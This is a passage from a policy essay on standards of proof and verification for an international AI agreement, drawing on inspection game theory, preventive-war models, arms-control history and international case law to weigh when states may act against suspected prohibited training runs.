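The two sides would have a better chance of agreeing on how good the test is. Before the agreement took effect, they could run the test at data centres they knew to be compliant and stage some violations for it to detect. They could then write the required strength of evidence into the agreement as a likelihood ratio. They would still have to negotiate a starting probability, but they could do that before either knew who would be accused.

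Some legal systems apply two standards to uncertain predictions, one for the probability and one for confidence in it. For example, a court might have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a person is likely to commit a violent crime. Jellema reports that, with one risk-assessment tool, the predicted risk had to be at least 65 per cent to give 90 per cent confidence that the risk was above 50 per cent. A similar rule could stop governments from acting on an estimate that one new report might overturn. The legal scholar Christopher Slobogin objects that this approach can make a low standard sound like a high one. It also resolves doubt in favour of the accused, although an uncertain estimate may be too low as easily as too high.

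Vague wording would hide these disagreements without resolving them. Jellema cites an experiment in which jury instructions using "very likely" and "extremely likely" produced essentially the same verdicts. In another study, judges' estimates of the probability needed for a short involuntary hospital commitment ranged from 1 to 56 per cent. In *The Use of Force Against States*, Waxman (2009) argues that rules of evidence for suspected weapons of mass destruction reflect policy choices about which risks to accept. If an AI agreement required only "convincing evidence", each government would make those choices for itself during the crisis.

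## How a violator plans around the inspectors

The threshold formula assumes that violations occur at a rate that doesn't depend on what the inspectors do. But a government that means to cheat will study the rule first, so how often violations happen, and how much a flag proves, depend partly on the rule itself. If inspectors look for unexplained rises in a data centre's power use, the government can run useless computations for months and then replace them with the prohibited training run, so that power use doesn't rise when the training starts. If the parties act only when two different tests raise a flag, the government needs to defeat only one of them.

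### The simplest inspection game

Game theorists start with one inspector and one inspected party. Each month the inspector decides whether to visit a data centre, and the party decides, without knowing the inspector's choice, whether to comply. In each cell below, the first number is the inspector's payoff and the second is the party's.

| | Comply | Violate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1, 0 | −6, −6 |
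| Do not inspect | 0, 0 | −25, 4 |

A visit costs the inspector 1 and always exposes a violation. If the inspector always visited, the party would comply and the visits would seem a waste of money, but if the inspector then stopped, the party would violate. In the only equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone, the inspector decides at random whether to visit and the party decides at random whether to violate.

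If the inspector visits with probability p, a party that violates gains 4(1 − p) − 6p on average. This equals the 0 it gets from complying when p is 40 per cent. If the party violates with probability v, the inspector loses (1 − v) + 6v on average by visiting and 25v by not visiting. These losses are equal when v is 5 per cent.

Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. Raising the party's loss from 6 to 16 halves the inspection rate to 20 per cent but leaves the violation rate at 5 per cent, because the inspector visits less often in response. Halving the cost of a visit halves the violation rate and leaves the inspection rate at 40 per cent. Cheaper inspections might therefore reduce cheating more than harsher penalties would, as long as inspectors can visit less often when they think a violation is unlikely.

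*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) applies the same reasoning to ticket inspectors in Munich. In equilibrium, the share of passengers they check should equal the fare divided by the fine, and the fines should exactly pay for the checks. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that fines covered only about half the cost. One reason Avenhaus gives for the shortfall is that habitual fare dodgers recognise the inspectors, so the checks are not truly random. A state with a secret training run would watch its inspectors much more closely than a fare dodger does.

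### Rationed visits and announced plans

Real inspectors can make only a limited number of visits. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (RAND Corporation, 1962), Dresher studied how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that might be nuclear tests.

In a simple case, there are two tremors and one inspection, and the violator gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector checks the first tremor, the violator sees this and can safely test during the second. The inspector's best plan is to check the first tremor with probability one third, which still leaves the violator an expected gain of one third. If the violator could not see whether the inspection had been used, the inspector could choose either tremor with equal probability, and the expected gain would be zero.

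For n events and m inspections, the violator's expected gain in this game is

C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. With ten suspicious tremors a year, the three inspections that the Soviet Union offered in 1963 would have left a violator expecting 0.48. The seven that the United States wanted would have left 0.04. A heavier penalty could have made three enough, but with these payoffs the gap between three and seven matters a great deal.

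In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler showed that an inspector can gain by announcing a plan and sticking to it. In the payoff table above, the inspector loses 1.25 a month on average in equilibrium. If it commits to visiting slightly more than 40 per cent of the time, the party does best by always complying and is no worse off than before. The inspector then loses only about 0.4 a month, the cost of the visits.

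An inspector who believes the party is complying will be tempted to skip visits, and the party knows this, so the commitment to inspect has to be binding. An AI agreement could fix the inspection rate in its text and use a jointly supervised random draw to choose the sites, keeping the result secret until inspectors arrive. Rates could differ between sites. At a small cluster where a successful violation is worth 1 instead of 4, a visit rate of about 14 per cent is enough to deter it. If small clusters were never visited, the violator would move to them.

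### Choosing how many false alarms to allow

Most tests are less reliable than these visits. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as an extension of statistical testing in which the inspected party chooses its behaviour strategically. The inspector sets the test's sensitivity, and with it the false-alarm rate, knowing the inspected party will respond.

In this example, a test estimates unexplained chip use with some random error, and a violation raises the average reading by one standard deviation (roughly the typical size of the error). The payoffs for violating are the same as before, and a false alarm lowers a complying party's payoff by 2.

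| False-alarm rate | Violations detected | Party's payoff from violating | Party's payoff from complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3.1 | −0.02 |
| 5% | 26% | 1.4 | −0.10 |
| 12% | 43% | −0.3 | −0.24 |

An inspector who sets the false-alarm rate at 1 per cent, to avoid accusing the innocent, gives the inspected party a strong incentive to cheat. In a version of the game that Avenhaus analyses, the inspector does best by announcing the lowest false-alarm rate that removes this incentive, which is just under 12 per cent.

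If inspections deter all cheating, every alarm is false. An inspector who judged each alarm by the probability that it was real would then ignore them all, and cheating would be worthwhile again. Inspectors therefore have to follow up alarms they expect to be false, even though the threshold formula alone would not justify it.

The parties can accept this only if a false alarm does little harm, for instance if it leads to another visit. If the penalty for a false alarm were 6, the same as for being caught, the party's expected payoff at the 12 per cent rate would be −0.72 from complying and −0.3 from violating, so it would do better to cheat. Harsh responses to weak evidence can therefore weaken deterrence, because they reduce the payoff from complying.

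### When to visit

Some inspection games reward the inspector for finding a violation early. *Compliance Quantified*, a 1996 book by Avenhaus and Morton Canty, deals with such games. In an example from Avenhaus, a thorough inspection at the end of each year is sure to expose any violation, and the inspector can add one visit during the year. The violator gains more the longer the violation goes undiscovered.

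If the extra visit always takes place after six months, a violator can start on the first day of the year or immediately after the visit. Either way it has six months. If the inspector instead picks a random date in the first 7.6 months, with later dates somewhat more likely, the expected time to detection falls to 4.4 months for any starting date in that period. (This assumes that the visit never misses a violation and never raises a false alarm.)

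Random timing has this advantage only if the violator must decide when to start before it sees the visit. Otherwise it can wait for the inspectors to leave. The random visit comes after 4.4 months on average, so a violator that waits would have an average of 7.6 months before the next inspection, which is worse for the inspector than the fixed date.

An agreement can avoid this problem by not limiting inspectors to a set number of visits. If inspectors come every 30 days, a violator can start a 20-day prohibited run when they leave and be certain of finishing. If visits average one every 30 days but are equally likely on any day, including the day after the last one, the violator cannot predict when inspectors will return. The chance of at least one visit during the run is then 1 − e^(−20/30), or 49 per cent, which is enough to deter it under the payoffs in the first table. At the same average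 rate, a six-day run would have an 18 per cent chance of a visit, which is too low to deter it, so inspectors would need to come about once every 12 days or rely on sensors.

### Attacking without conclusive evidence

Inspection games assume that someone can check for violations. When inspectors have no access, a government may have to decide whether to attack on suspicion. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) examines power shifts caused by a state's decision to arm. If a rival can see that decision perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and there is no war. If the state can arm undetected, it may hope to finish before its rival finds out, and a rival that fears this may attack without conclusive evidence.

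A small game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A government has no evidence about whether another state has a secret project. The government loses 20 if it attacks and 100 if it leaves a real project alone. The other state loses 15 by running a project, gains 30 from the project if nobody attacks, and loses 40 if it is attacked, whether or not it has a project. In equilibrium, the state has a project 20 per cent of the time and the government attacks 50 per cent of the time, so four attacks in five hit a state with no project.

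Doubling the shift in power doubles the government's loss from a missed project to 200 and the other state's gain to 60. The government then attacks 75 per cent of the time, even though the chance of a project has fallen to 10 per cent. Reducing the government's loss from attacking, from 20 to 10 in the original game, has a similar drawback. The government still attacks half the time, but nine in ten attacks hit a state with no project.

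Even modest transparency can prevent this. If the government had a 22 per cent chance of detecting a project before it finished, and attacked only on detection, the other state would do better not to start one. With the larger shift in power, the chance of detection would have to be just over 45 per cent. These figures assume that an attack stops the project. The threat to attack would be much less credible against an AI project that had already copied its weights elsewhere.

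### How suspicion grows without news

A state can also be partway through a project. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models a government that watches another state's nuclear programme and attacks when it thinks a weapon is close. The programme has an early stage and a late one. In each period the programme may advance, and the watching government may learn which stage it has reached. Without a deal, the programme never stops, so the watching government becomes more suspicious in each period without news.

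Bas and Coe derive a formula for how strongly an observer should suspect that a programme has reached its late stage. Suppose the programme has a 5 per cent chance each month of reaching that stage, and then a 10 per cent chance each month of producing a weapon. After a year without news, the observer should put the chance that the programme is in the late stage at 30 per cent, so an attack at that point would have a 70 per cent chance of hitting a programme still in its early stage.

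However long the observer waits, its estimate never rises above 47 per cent. The model assumes that everyone learns at once when a state acquires a nuclear weapon, so not seeing one is evidence against a late-stage programme. An AI project, however, could finish in secret. The last three columns below apply the same monthly chances to such a project.

| Months without news | Nuclear programme in late stage | AI project still early | AI project in late stage | AI project finished |
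|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| 12 | 30% | 54% | 23% | 23% |
| 24 | 40% | 29% | 19% | 52% |

After a year, an attack on the AI project is as likely to come too late as to catch the project in its late stage, and after two years it is probably too late. A government with no news of a suspected AI project therefore has less reason to keep waiting than one watching a nuclear programme, but by the time it has strong suspicions, an attack may achieve little.

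The effect of faster progress depends on the stage. If the monthly chance of leaving the early stage of the nuclear programme doubles to 10 per cent, the observer's suspicion that the programme is in its late stage reaches 30 per cent after about five months. If the late stage becomes twice as fast instead, suspicion levels off at 21 per cent, because a programme that had got that far would probably have finished. But a faster late stage also leaves the observer less time to detect it. With a 10 per cent chance each month of learning the programme's stage, the observer would fail to detect a late-stage programme in time 71 per cent of the time, up from 53 per cent, so it might have to attack on weaker suspicion.

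Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* (2017) warns, based on this work, that better intelligence, sabotage and preparations for an attack can have unintended effects, and that a policy that discourages one state may encourage another. One plausible reason is that a government that trusts its intelligence can risk leaving an early-stage programme alone, which makes it safer for another state to start one.

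A state can also use its programme to bargain. In later work on nonproliferation deals, Bas and Coe find that agreement is most likely when a programme is rudimentary or close to success. The late deals have to be more generous, so a state that expects one may refuse an early deal and continue its programme. Under an AI agreement, a government might secretly stockpile chips in the hope that others would offer it concessions to stop. Members could discourage this by refusing to reward violations, but that would be hard to maintain when a project was weeks from finishing.

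### Why better evidence can be dangerous to provide

States could solve much of this by opening their sites, but they often refuse. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much about the inspected state's weaknesses that the other side would rather exploit them than keep the deal.

In their model, one state can arm and the other monitors it. Ignoring the small discount for a one-period delay, the inspected state will comply if

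[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k,

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring exposes it, S is the largest reward the other side can offer for compliance, G is the gain from successful arming and k is its cost. The state loses the reward if the other side detects the arming or if the arming succeeds, since success is visible.

With S at 2, G at 10 and k at 0.1, monitoring has to expose 16 per cent of attempts in each period when λ is 5 per cent, 39 per cent when λ is 10 per cent and 94 per cent when λ is 20 per cent. A violator that can move faster therefore requires much closer monitoring, other things being equal.

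Coe and Vaynman find that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two sides could always reach a deal, no matter how fast the violator armed or how slowly the other side responded. With perfect monitoring, a violation would leave the other side in the same military position as if there had been no deal, and until then both would save the cost of an arms race. This holds only if the deal itself gives a state no military advantage when it breaks out. An agreement that made one side dismantle its chips while the other kept its own would not meet that condition.

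Inspectors also see things they were not sent to check. Between the world wars, Britain resisted the inspections needed for a general limit on arms because it feared exposing its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without them. The most successful agreements of the period covered large warships, which governments could count through ordinary spying. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in Cold War negotiations and in Iraq's dealings with inspectors after 1991. They estimate that these three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The fear of exposure may not have caused all of that spending, but the problem arose in some of the largest rivalries on record.

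How many secrets an inspection could expose depends on what else is at the site. Enrichment plants are few and large, and inspectors can check them without touring many military bases. Verifying a ban on assembling warheads would require access to bases where small workshops could do the work. Similarly, inspecting a commercial data centre should reveal less than searching an intelligence agency's computers for a hidden training run. If an agreement exempted the agency's computers, a violator could hide the run there.

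Daley applies the argument to a possible deal in which the United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size on covered chips. Neither would have to limit its development. Laboratories and data centres would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories and request access when the two did not match. Better AI analysis would help the secretariat spot an undeclared run, but it would also help a rival infer more from the same records. A government might therefore have to judge a disclosure by what a rival could infer from it using future models.

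Daley thinks such a deal makes sense only if both countries expect a small lead to be temporary. A country that expected a lasting monopoly would not want to give its rival warning. (Gan's model of an AI pause leaves out what a country loses by exposing its secrets.)

Cryptography may ease the trade-off. An article in Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is correct without showing the data. A laboratory could in principle prove that a run stayed below the limit without revealing its training code. But the proof would cover only the computation the laboratory chose to submit. Inspectors would still need to look for undeclared chips in places that a government might have other reasons to keep closed.

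## What international law allows before a violation is proved

A government that suspects a prohibited training run in a closed facility may never be able to prove it. International courts and inspectors have dealt with similar doubts about sea mines, fish stocks and nuclear material. They often accept weaker evidence when delay could do lasting harm, but most of the measures they allow on that evidence are mild. The rules on military force are much stricter, and an AI agreement could do little to relax them.

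### Proof for a final judgment

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides legal disputes between states. Its statute does not set a standard of proof, and the judges seem to apply different standards in different cases. According to *Consistency in the ICJ’s Approach to the Standard of Proof* (2022), scholars have linked the choice of standard to the stage of the case, its subject, the Court's role and the legal rule at issue.

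Grave accusations need the strongest proof. The International Court of Justice applied this standard in *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, killing 45 people. Britain argued that Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's connivance. The judges rejected this argument because the evidence did not reach the degree of certainty that such a grave charge required.

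Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines either, but it won on this point. The judges reasoned that a state has exclusive control of its territory, so its accuser often cannot get direct evidence and may rely more freely on inference. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers must have spent at least two hours within sight of Albanian lookouts. Albania had also guarded the strait closely, yet it never warned ships about the minefield. The judges held Albania responsible for the explosions by 11 votes to five.

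An accuser could argue in the same way that missing chips, unexplained power use and a refusal to admit inspectors together support the conclusion that there is a hidden data centre, even if none of them would alone. But the judges gave special weight to indirect evidence only when the facts led logically to a single conclusion. Chips can also go missing through theft or bad record-keeping, so the accuser would have to rule those out.

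Three weeks after the explosions, the British navy swept the strait for mines against Albania's wishes. Britain later said it had wanted to secure the mines as evidence before anyone removed them. The judges held unanimously that the sweep violated Albanian sovereignty, but imposed no penalty beyond declaring this. By the same reasoning, a government could not lawfully send agents into a foreign data centre to seize its records, even if it feared the operator might delete them.

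The International Court of Justice described its standard of proof more fully in *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007). It required "fully conclusive" evidence for charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, but only a high level of certainty for the charge that Serbia had failed to prevent or punish genocide. The judges found overwhelming evidence of mass killings in many parts of Bosnia, but conclusive evidence of intent to destroy the Bosnian Muslims only at Srebrenica, where Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men.

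The same judgment held that a state's duty to prevent genocide begins when it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. A government with influence over the killers therefore has to use it before anyone can prove genocide, but only by lawful means.

On 19 November 2026, the International Court of Justice found in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority, in 2017. Becker and Trapp (2026) point out in *The Court Has Now Opened the Door* that Myanmar is the first state the Court has held directly responsible for genocide. The judges split nine to six, according to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*. The six dissenters did not doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious abuses, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them. Klamberg (2026) notes in *The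 Only Reasonable Inference* that both sides applied the same test, under which genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. They disagreed about which inferences the evidence allowed.

The case took seven years, and the judges still split over intent. This supports the MIRI draft's decision not to require proof of intent.

### Orders before the final judgment

The International Court of Justice can order provisional measures to protect the rights in dispute until its final judgment. It did so in the case against Myanmar, long before it could decide whether the accusation was true. *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2020) lists the conditions for such an order. The Court must appear to have jurisdiction, the rights that the applicant claims must be at least plausible, and the measures must be linked to those rights. There must also be a real and imminent risk of irreparable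 harm before the final decision.

The evidence in 2020 came mainly from a UN fact-finding mission, which had found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that serious crimes had taken place and that the factors pointing to genocidal intent were present. The judges decided they did not need to determine intent at that stage. They unanimously ordered provisional measures (Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect, *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, 2026). Myanmar had to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report regularly on its compliance.

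The threshold formula helps explain why such weak evidence was enough. The Genocide Convention already prohibited most of what the order prohibited, so Myanmar would have lost very little by obeying if it was innocent. A missed violation could have led to thousands of deaths. An order to keep computer records and stay below an agreed FLOP limit would do similarly little harm to a compliant AI company, unlike an order to shut down its data centres.

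Evidence good enough for an interim order may not be good enough for a final judgment. Myanmar argued that judges could not rely on the fact-finding mission's conclusions because the mission had applied a lower standard than the Court. Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) recommended using the mission's reports as leads and testing them against witnesses, satellite images and documents. The Court eventually gave considerable weight to material from another UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar (IIMM), because the IIMM's methods were demanding, according to the IIMM's *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*. AI inspectors might similarly need to write a quick report to justify a pause and a more rigorous one to justify a penalty.

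A later order had much greater consequences. Russia had justified its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide, and Ukraine asked the Court to declare the accusation false. On 16 March the judges said they had no evidence to support the accusation and doubted that the Genocide Convention allowed a state to use force against another on such grounds. They ordered Russia, by 13 votes to two, to suspend its military operations. In February 2024, however, the Court concluded that it had no jurisdiction over Ukraine's claim that the invasion broke the Convention. An early order can therefore be wrong about a court's powers as well as about the facts.

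The Court can act quickly when it has to, but the accused state does not always obey.

| Case | Request | Order | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany v. United States (LaGrand) | 2 March 1999 | 3 March 1999 | 1 | Arizona executed the German prisoner the same day |
| India v. Pakistan (Jadhav) | 8 May 2017 | 18 May 2017 | 10 | Pakistan did not execute the Indian prisoner while the case continued |
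| The Gambia v. Myanmar | 11 November 2019 | 23 January 2020 | 73 | Myanmar failed to preserve evidence as ordered |
| Ukraine v. Russia | 26 February 2022 | 16 March 2022 | 18 | Russia continued the war |

These well-known cases are not a representative sample, but the orders differed in how much they required. Pakistan only had to keep one prisoner alive, which India could check, while Russia would have had to give up a war. In 2026, the Court found that Myanmar had broken the order to preserve evidence. A Rohingya organisation had reported in January 2025 that the military was still not complying with the 2020 order, according to JURIST's *Myanmar military continues genocidal practices against Rohingya despite ICJ order* (2025).

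The International Court of Justice ruled in 2001 that its provisional measures are legally binding, but it cannot enforce them. An AI agreement that relied on legal orders would have the same weakness at hidden sites, but at a monitored data centre, inspectors could at least see within hours whether the operator had obeyed an order to pause.

A new agreement would also have to give a court or panel jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never made a general acceptance. A dedicated panel would probably work better than the ICJ, because a six-day run would end before a court that took ten days could rule. Judges can decide within a day, as they did with the LaGrand order.

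### Precaution and the duty to keep looking

Environmental law deals with cases where everyone may agree about what a company or state is doing, but not about how dangerous it is. The dispute in *The Gambia v. Myanmar* was instead about what people had done and why. An AI agreement would have both problems. Inspectors might, for example, know the exact size of a training run without knowing what the finished model could do.

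Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN environment conference, is the best-known statement of the precautionary principle. Under it, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason for postponing" cost-effective measures to prevent it. This rules out one argument for delay, but it sets no minimum probability of harm and does not specify which measures are reasonable. States also disagree about whether the principle is a general rule of law. The principle is only a starting point for deciding how much proof to require.

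In 1999, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea came closer to applying precaution in a real dispute. Australia, New Zealand and Japan disagreed about whether the southern bluefin tuna was recovering from overfishing. Japan had begun an experimental fishing programme on top of its normal catch, and argued that it would produce the data needed to settle the question. Australia and New Zealand feared it would damage the stock.

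Within 28 days of the request, the tribunal ordered all three countries to keep to their last agreed catch limits (6,065 tonnes a year for Japan). Japan could continue its experiment only if the others agreed or if the catch counted towards its limit. The judges admitted that they could not conclusively assess the scientific evidence, but called for "prudence and caution" without naming the precautionary principle. In August 2000, a separate arbitration panel decided that it had no jurisdiction and revoked the order.

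The tuna order would be a good model for a dispute about whether a new training method is dangerous. The judges returned everyone to the last agreed limits without having to decide whose scientists were right. That limited the harm to Japan if its scientists turned out to be correct. This approach would work less well if the last agreed limit were a number of FLOP, because better algorithms could make a training run below the limit dangerous while the dispute continued.

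A precautionary measure can also last too long. Article 5.7 of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant health addresses this. It lets a country restrict imports provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient for a proper risk assessment. The country must base the restriction on the information available, seek more, and review the measure within a reasonable time.

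Japan failed this test in a case the WTO's Appellate Body decided in 1999. Japan had required exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit, in case a treatment that worked on one variety failed on another. The Appellate Body agreed that Japan had not looked for the information needed to assess this risk properly and had not reviewed the rule within a reasonable time, although the obligation to review it had existed for only about four years. Japan had less excuse for the delay because the evidence would have been fairly easy to collect.

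One draft AI agreement already includes a similar rule with a fixed deadline. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is closely related to the MIRI draft and accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It would set up an agency whose director-general could lower the FLOP limits immediately if inaction posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless a council of member states approved it. If the council could not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority vote would decide.

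That arrangement lets inspectors act on a worrying research result without first proving that it is dangerous, and the time limit limits the harm to everyone else if an official is mistaken. Thirty days may be too short for scientists to learn much, and the council could keep renewing the change. The WTO rule would help by requiring the agency to show at each renewal what it had done to find out more.

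Two recent advisory opinions treat precaution as a duty as well as a justification. In May 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states must take all necessary measures against marine pollution from greenhouse gases, even without scientific certainty, in which case they must apply the precautionary approach. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that precaution helps to determine how much care states must take to prevent significant harm to the climate. Neither opinion is binding, but both interpret duties that already bind states.

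Governments might one day face a similar argument that a country hosting a risky AI training run must regulate it before anyone can prove the danger. No court has yet extended the climate opinions to AI. Those opinions concern what a state must do about activities under its own control. They do not allow one state to attack another's power stations as a precaution, and they would not allow an attack on its data centres either.

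### When inspectors cannot verify

The IAEA can respond to a possible violation without proving that one occurred. Under its standard safeguards agreement with non-nuclear-weapon states, its board may act if it finds that inspectors cannot confirm that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons. The board can then report the matter to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Where applicable, it can also suspend the agency's assistance, demand the return of equipment and suspend the state's membership rights.

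Under another clause, if the board decides that an action by the state is "essential and urgent" for verification, it can require that action without delay, even if the state has started a formal dispute. This prevents a government from using legal argument to gain time.

The IAEA used both powers in North Korea's case. In February 1993 its board declared access to the two suspected waste sites essential and urgent, and on 1 April the board found, among other things, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

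Under the IAEA rule, a lack of evidence can hurt the accused state. This gives the state a reason to let inspectors in, whereas under an ordinary standard of proof it would benefit from keeping them out. The agreement also gives innocent states some protection, because the board must consider how much assurance the inspections have already provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

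The book's draft treaty would go further. If the agency judged that it could not be sufficiently sure what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to power them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. This would stop a possible violation instead of only reporting it, so it could work within a short response window. But much of the verification technology is unfinished, so the agency might be unable to verify the use of chips even when their owners had cooperated fully, and the rule would then shut down many innocent data centres at the start.

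An agreement could reduce that problem by basing the response on why verification failed. If an operator had blocked an inspection or removed a sensor, a quick shutdown would be reasonable. If the inspectors' own equipment had failed, the operator could keep running existing models with slower connections between chips. The draft allows such restrictions, which would make a false alarm less harmful.

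### What a state may do by itself

A government does not need to prove a violation before doing something unfriendly that it was already free to do. If no treaty obliges it to sell chips to another country, it can stop selling them on suspicion. Lawyers call this retorsion. An AI agreement that guaranteed members access to chips could make this response harder, so any such guarantee should have an exception for suspected violations.

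A state may respond to another state's breach with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be illegal, such as suspending a trade agreement. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Countermeasures must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and they may not involve force. A state can take urgent countermeasures to preserve its rights without first giving the usual notice.

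The commission set no standard of proof for countermeasures. If a state takes them and there was no breach, that state has itself broken the law and may owe compensation. This puts some of the cost of a false alarm on the accuser, which should discourage weak accusations. Countries with a great deal to lose from a real violation would probably accept that risk if the countermeasure were a week's suspension of trade. A small country that could face a large claim for damages might not act even on strong evidence.

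### Force before an attack

The United Nations Charter bans states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force when it finds a threat to the peace, even if no attack has occurred. Under Article 51, states also have an inherent right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures necessary to maintain peace.

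Lawyers disagree about whether a state can defend itself against an attack that has not yet begun. Supporters of such a right usually rely on the *Caroline* incident. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels against British rule. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The response also had to be proportionate. Britain accepted the test and argued that it had met it.

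In terms of the threshold formula, Webster allowed force only when no time was left for another check. But the *Caroline* test also requires the attack to be so close and so obvious that further evidence would add little, so the standard of proof does not fall as the deadline approaches. A covert training project would rarely meet that test, because the government watching it would be uncertain about both the project and its purpose.

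The strictest reading of Article 51 allows a state to use force only once an attack has begun. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 member states, has opposed attempts to reinterpret the article. Many Western governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, as did a panel of senior figures that advised the UN Secretary-General in 2004. The ICJ left open whether this is lawful in its 1986 judgment on US actions against Nicaragua. Far fewer governments accept force against a threat that is still developing, and the 2004 panel thought such cases should go to the Security Council.

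The United States took this minority position in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that terrorists and hostile states with weapons of mass destruction might give no visible warning, so the idea of an imminent threat had to change. It also argued that the greater the threat, the stronger the case for acting first, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack". When it invaded Iraq the next year, however, it relied mainly on earlier Security Council resolutions for its formal legal case.

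The strategy's reasoning has the same flaw as a threshold calculation with a very large M, in that almost any probability seems to justify force. A state could also use the argument against the United States, whose AI projects might look just as threatening to China. Other governments therefore have good reason to reject the doctrine, whatever they think of a particular threat.

Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a more limited test in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2012. His principles concern attacks by armed groups, not states. To judge whether an attack is imminent, a government should consider

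- how immediate the threat is and what kind of threat it is
- how probable an attack is
- whether it would belong to a continuing pattern of attacks
- how much harm it would do
- whether there will be later chances to stop it with less harm to others.

The final factor is whether this may be the last opportunity to act. If a group planning a bombing is about to disappear into a city, its intended victim might treat the attack as imminent even without knowing its date or place. Bethlehem still required a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an attack was imminent, so even a threat of great harm would not justify acting on almost no evidence. Britain and Australia endorsed his list of factors in 2017, but many other governments have not.

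These factors are close to the variables in the threshold formula, but they would still not justify bombing a data centre just because its owner had trained a prohibited model. Suppose that intelligence agencies find a hidden run a week before the violator can copy the weights abroad. This may be the last chance to prevent the capability, but there may be later chances to prevent an armed attack, if the violator is planning one at all. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of lawyers' application of international law to cyber operations, also requires the attacker to be clearly committed to an armed attack, which a training run alone would not show.

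Supporters of a ban on superintelligence would reply that a sufficiently powerful model could kill everyone even if nobody had decided to attack. A government that was sure of this would probably act regardless of legal advice. But the law of self-defence developed to deal with attacks by people, and most governments would have to accept a large change in it before merely creating a dangerous machine counted as an attack.

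### What an AI agreement could change

States can set almost any standard of proof for measures they consent to in advance. An AI agreement could allow a pause when a violation is plausible, make temporary restrictions expire, and treat a failure to allow verification as grounds for action. Its members could also choose who decides. The book's draft treaty would put all five permanent members of the Security Council on its 15-member executive council, but most decisions would need only a majority, so neither the United States nor China could block an emergency limit alone, although each can veto a Security Council resolution.

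The draft is also meant to authorise force. If there is "credible evidence" that a country is developing superintelligence, or is about to, any member could take necessary and proportionate "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes. These would be a last resort, and except in emergencies members would have to try measures such as sanctions first. The draft cites Article 51, on the grounds that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defence.

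Authorising a strike in a treaty would not make it lawful. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's obligations under the Charter prevail over its obligations under other treaties. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries that have not joined it, but the draft claims authority to act against non-members. A strike on a non-member would still need Security Council approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

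Members might have a stronger case for acting against one another because they had consented to such action beforehand. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in member states in grave circumstances such as genocide, though it has never carried out an intervention on that basis. Lawyers dispute whether advance consent remains valid if the government objects when the troops arrive. A violator would certainly object, and could also announce that it was leaving the agreement.

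Another problem with the draft is that it requires a majority vote of the executive council to inspect a suspected site, but no vote to launch a military strike. The inspection requires "credible information" and the strike "credible evidence". A member can complain afterwards that another has misused its powers, but by then the data centre may have been destroyed. Requiring a vote before any irreversible action would not make a strike lawful under the Charter, but it would prevent one government from deciding alone that its evidence was credible.

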